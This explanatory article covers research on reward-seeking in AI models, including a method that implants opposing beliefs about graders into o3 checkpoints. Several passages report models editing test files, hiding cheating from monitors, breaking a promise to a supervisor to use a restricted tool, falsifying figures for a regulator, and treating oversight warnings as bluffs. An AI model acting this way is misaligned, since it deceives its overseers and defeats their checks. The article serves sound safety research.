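If GPT-6.2 Astra recognised 92 per cent of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its measured rate of 0.8 per cent would correspond to 10 per cent in the scenarios it didn't recognise. It would have to recognise about 99 per cent of them to be as bad as Gemini 3.8 Flash appears to be. Recognition that reliable seems unlikely across 25 varied scenarios, so a large part of the gap between the two models is probably real. The calculation is much weaker evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary tasks.

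If developers reduce cheating by removing the loopholes from training, the model has nothing to gain by cheating and may never learn to. If they leave the loopholes in and penalise the cheats they catch, they also reward the model for cheating where they won't notice, as with Byrnes's penalty for lying. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to hide from monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute has found models that conceal their cheating, though it didn't establish that training had taught them to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the institute tested in the summer of 2026 cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

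## OpenAI's o3 checkpoints and the measurement of reward-seeking

A model that pursues its task and a model that pursues its grader's approval behave alike whenever the grader rewards the task, so developers can't tell from a low rate of cheating which one they have trained. In July 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a method for telling them apart. The researchers change what a model believes its grader rewards, then check whether its behaviour changes to match.

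Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, so the boat that circled the lagoon does not qualify. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a model in use. A model may seek reward on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation, so a measurement applies only to the kind of task it covers.

Sometimes the model's written reasoning shows that it is seeking reward. The researchers asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their transcripts. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match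 what it finally does.

Researchers could also state a grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. When GPT-5.5 was given one prompt in which the grader's preference conflicted with what users wanted, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. A model devoted to users and a model trying to impress the test's real grader would both have done this, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

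### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead implant the belief through further training. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, set in a world where OpenAI's grader prefers a certain style of code. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because a model trained on such examples might simply copy them. The researchers then train the model being studied to predict this text, much as in pretraining. Jose and Stastny used the same kind of training to change Llama's opinion of cheating.

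Most of the tests concern small matters of style in the programming language Python. A programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer loop, put text in single or double quotation marks, and write code that recovers from errors or stops at them. The researchers chose these features because neither option is more correct than the other, so a shift towards one is evidence of whose preference the model is following.

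The effect of a single implanted belief would be hard to interpret. Suppose the documents say only that the grader prefers comprehensions, and the model's use of them rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The model may be serving the grader, or it may assume that graders reward what users want and be serving the users. Or the documents may just have reminded the model of comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in their early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the change which authority the model was trying to please.

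They therefore set the grader against a second authority and train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that the other authority $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The second copy learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the result as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

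where each rate is the share of that copy's answers that contain the feature. The invented rates below show how three different models might score if $f$ is the use of comprehensions and $D$ is the users.

| The model | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 70% | 30% | +40 points |
| Follows the users | 30% | 70% | −40 points |
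| Ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A model that gave both authorities equal weight would also score zero. The gap therefore measures which of the two named authorities influences the model more, and a third that nobody thought to include might influence it more than either.

For most comparisons, the researchers replace each rate $p$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a rate close to 100 per cent has little room to rise. The 40-point gap between 30 and 70 per cent is 1.69 in log-odds, the same as the 8-point gap between 90 and 98 per cent.

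### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, which are versions saved at different stages of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more capable. OpenAI hadn't yet given these checkpoints any safety training. The researchers used four authorities: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which served as a control because it should matter little in coding. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions, and ran them on 14 coding tests.

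On average, the grader gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. If the later checkpoints had become more responsive to everything in the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

Results varied considerably around the average. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but on a set of ordinary programming exercises the researchers put the probability of any rise at only 60 to 81 per cent, depending on which authority was set against the grader. On coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, the gap between grader and users was more likely to have shrunk than grown. Ten of the 14 tests put the model in suspicious situations, such as a chance to disable a monitor, because the researchers expected these to make it think more about grading. The trend may therefore be weaker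 in everyday work.

They put the probability that the average grader gap across all the tests rose at practically 100 per cent. This estimate accounts for random variation in the sampled answers but not in the extra training, because they trained each copy only once. When they repeated one such training run five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

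The researchers also looked for other explanations. Later checkpoints recalled the documents more often while reasoning, which could widen the gap even if their motives hadn't changed. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, but on each of the ten added tests this filter left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers. The gap also grew among answers of similar length, so longer reasoning didn't explain the rise. Perhaps a later checkpoint finds it easier to believe that a grader cares about quotation marks than that OpenAI's leadership does. When asked to rate the documents, the late checkpoint rated them as slightly less realistic than the early one did, by roughly the same amount for every authority. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may not reflect how far the training convinced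 it.

The trend also comes from a single training run. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but weak evidence about how often it does.

### Broken promises and false reports

Because few people care which quotation marks a model uses, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with documents about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

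In the main test, the model needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish a programming task. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
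| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at about the same high rate before it saw any documents, so documents saying that the grader rewards completion made little difference. When the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, the model kept its promise in 91 per cent of cases. Those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so loyalty to its developers doesn't explain the change.

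A second test gave a similar result. The model could avoid a bad outcome only by falsifying figures in a report to a regulator, and the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what the grader supposedly preferred than the early checkpoint's did.

These results are much more worrying than those on style, though they come from two tests and two checkpoints. OpenAI also trained o3 further before releasing it, so they don't describe the released model. The low rate of broken promises is somewhat encouraging for a developer, since it suggests that rewarding honesty can produce honest behaviour even in a strongly reward-seeking model. But that behaviour depends on what the model believes about the grader, which may be different in its next task.

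### Models trained to please and models trained to cheat

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models for which they knew the answer. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority every time on the short Python problems. On the other three tests it failed for one pairing, because the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

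The researchers blame the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. When asked directly, the version trained to please users named users as its authority 82 per cent of the time, while the other two versions named theirs 94 and 99 per cent of the time. But in tests of behaviour, the user-trained version followed its authority in 72 per cent of cases, about as often as the others, so the method could still be at fault.

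Stronger support comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained independently. Redwood rewarded them for passing the tests on coding tasks, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared how each model and its original version used comprehensions in short Python problems. The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b was more inclined to cheat than Kimi K2.5.

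The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why these models changed their coding style to suit the grader. Being rewarded for cheating seems to have taught them to care more generally about whatever gets a good mark. This resembles the spread of bad behaviour in Anthropic's coding environments, except that here the trait that spread could itself earn reward.

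### Reward hints in a toy environment

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* had earlier tested early, late and released versions of o3 on a much simpler task. The prompt asked for either an odd or an even number, but also contained a hint that the other kind earned reward. As training for capabilities went on, the model increasingly followed the hint over the instruction.

The researchers changed the hint's label to test whether the model used the hint only because something so conspicuous seemed to be there for that purpose. As training went on, the model followed hints labelled "score" or "grade" more often, but it didn't follow hints labelled "cost" or "loss", which are quantities to be minimized, so it was responding to the label's meaning. By the end of training, it would even decode and follow a hint written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language.

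Confusion about the instructions doesn't fully explain this either. The late version still sometimes followed the hint after the researchers had told it emphatically that they didn't want this and would consider it misaligned. It also did so after a warning that a person would read its reasoning whenever it broke the instructions, and in some of these cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

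The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. Safety training probably explains much of the difference, but it may have hidden the tendency rather than removed it. One of the researchers argues that the training can't have removed it entirely, because the released model still cheated on some tasks and some of its better behaviour occurred when it recognised an alignment test.

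### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A trick such as skipping a difficult test works only in tasks that have such a test, but working out what the grader will reward can raise a model's score in almost any task. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect reinforcement learning to favour the second strategy more as developers train models on more varied tasks. Suppose 1,000 kinds of task each have a different grading flaw. A model could learn 1,000 separate tricks, each reinforced by a thousandth of its training, or one strategy that all of its training reinforces.

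Turner now accepts that pretraining can lead a model to think about reward from the start. Once training has strengthened this tendency, it may be hard to remove. For example, if developers start to penalise broken promises, a model that wants approval will keep its promises wherever it expects the penalty. It then earns full reward, so training does not push it to want something else.

Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic, whose monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned one. A model can notice a grader and ignore it, so awareness alone doesn't show reward-seeking. A preoccupation with grading can also have consequences outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to understand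 how their scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Responding to a test without a goal

The o3 results need not mean that the models want anything, including reward. Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* for clues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and act accordingly. A volunteer who realises that an experiment is about cruelty may behave more cruelly because the researchers seem to hope for it. On a dissenting reading of the o3 results, language models do something similar. They use what they learned in pretraining to recognise a test and reason about what it is probably testing for, and training reinforces this because such guesses tend to score well.

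This reading is compatible with the grader gap, which measures how much behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, not whether the model has a goal. When a situation doesn't look like a test, a habit set off by test-like clues should fade, whereas a model with a settled desire for approval should keep looking for someone to please. The weaker trend on ordinary programming exercises fits the habit explanation slightly better, but those exercises are also tests, and the model may have recalled the implanted beliefs less often there.

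A model that guesses what a test demands, whether from habit or desire, can pass an honesty test without being honest in general. The difference between habit and desire matters to a developer mainly because it affects how far the behaviour will spread.

### Approval as an end or as a means

The grader gap also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. An experiment could test this by changing what the model believes about the grader's power. A model that sought approval only to avoid retraining should stop seeking it from a grader it believed had no influence on its training.

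Alex Mallen describes a wider family of motives in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. Training favours some patterns of thought over others, and a pattern is "fit" if it continues to influence the AI's behaviour after selection. A *fitness-seeker* aims at this influence itself, or at something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward. Mallen thinks these motives are plausible because each is a single, simple goal that works throughout training. He distinguishes fitness-seekers from *schemers*, which want to survive training to achieve some later aim.

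One agent might pursue only the reward on its current episode. Another might aim to be deployed, and give up reward now if that improves its chances. The two may behave identically in ordinary training.

Mallen suggests an "honest test" that could distinguish an agent that wants reward now from one that wants to be chosen. Developers truthfully offer the AI full control of its own training on an isolated computer. The first agent should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then refuse to deploy it, while the second should decline. The test depends on the agent trusting the offer, because an agent that suspects a trap may also decline.

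Tests like this can leave developers with the agents that are hardest to detect. Suppose that out of 100 trained models, 60 want reward now, 10 want to be chosen and 30 want what their developers intended. If developers find and discard nine tenths of the first group, 46 models remain. The share that want what their developers intended rises from 30 to 65 per cent, but the share that want to be chosen also rises, from 10 to 22 per cent. If developers train against the test instead of discarding the models that fail it, they may also teach the first group to stop believing the offer.

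The reward hints given to o3 look a little like an honest test, and commenters disagreed about what the model had revealed. One argued that an agent hoping to be chosen would be unlikely to follow the hint so openly, so the model was probably close to one that wants reward now. One of the researchers replied that nobody can tell. The model often reasoned that it wouldn't get caught or that its developers secretly approved, and companies seldom retrain a model heavily over such minor misbehaviour. A model with longer-term aims could therefore have followed the hint at little risk.

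### What happens when nobody is grading

An agent that wants a grader's approval has a reason to behave well only if it expects a grader to see what it does. Suppose an AI research assistant can either check its results or skip the checks. Skipping them gains it 0.2 points toward its other aims, but loses it 1 point of approval if a grader is looking. If it thinks a grader is looking with probability $p$, it will check its results only when $p$ is above 0.2. Developers watching it during training, when $p$ was close to 1, would have seen it check its results carefully.

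Redwood Research also considers agents that act as if they are in training, however strong the evidence that they are not. Such an agent would keep checking its results in real use. Training may somewhat favour these agents, because an agent that wrongly concludes that nobody is grading it will slack off and lose reward. But this pressure is weak if the agent is never as sure during training that it is unobserved as it will be in real use.

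The effect of removing the grader also depends on the agent's other aims. If those are decent, it may do better work without a grader than with a flawed one. An agent that seeks approval also suits some jobs, such as monitoring another copy of itself, because it gains nothing by covering up that copy's misconduct as long as developers would reward it for reporting it.

Developers could keep grading a model's work after release, so that the model is correct to expect grading. This would help with work that people can check, but much less with a safety analysis whose errors no grader can find, because an agent that wants approval gains nothing there from being right rather than merely convincing.
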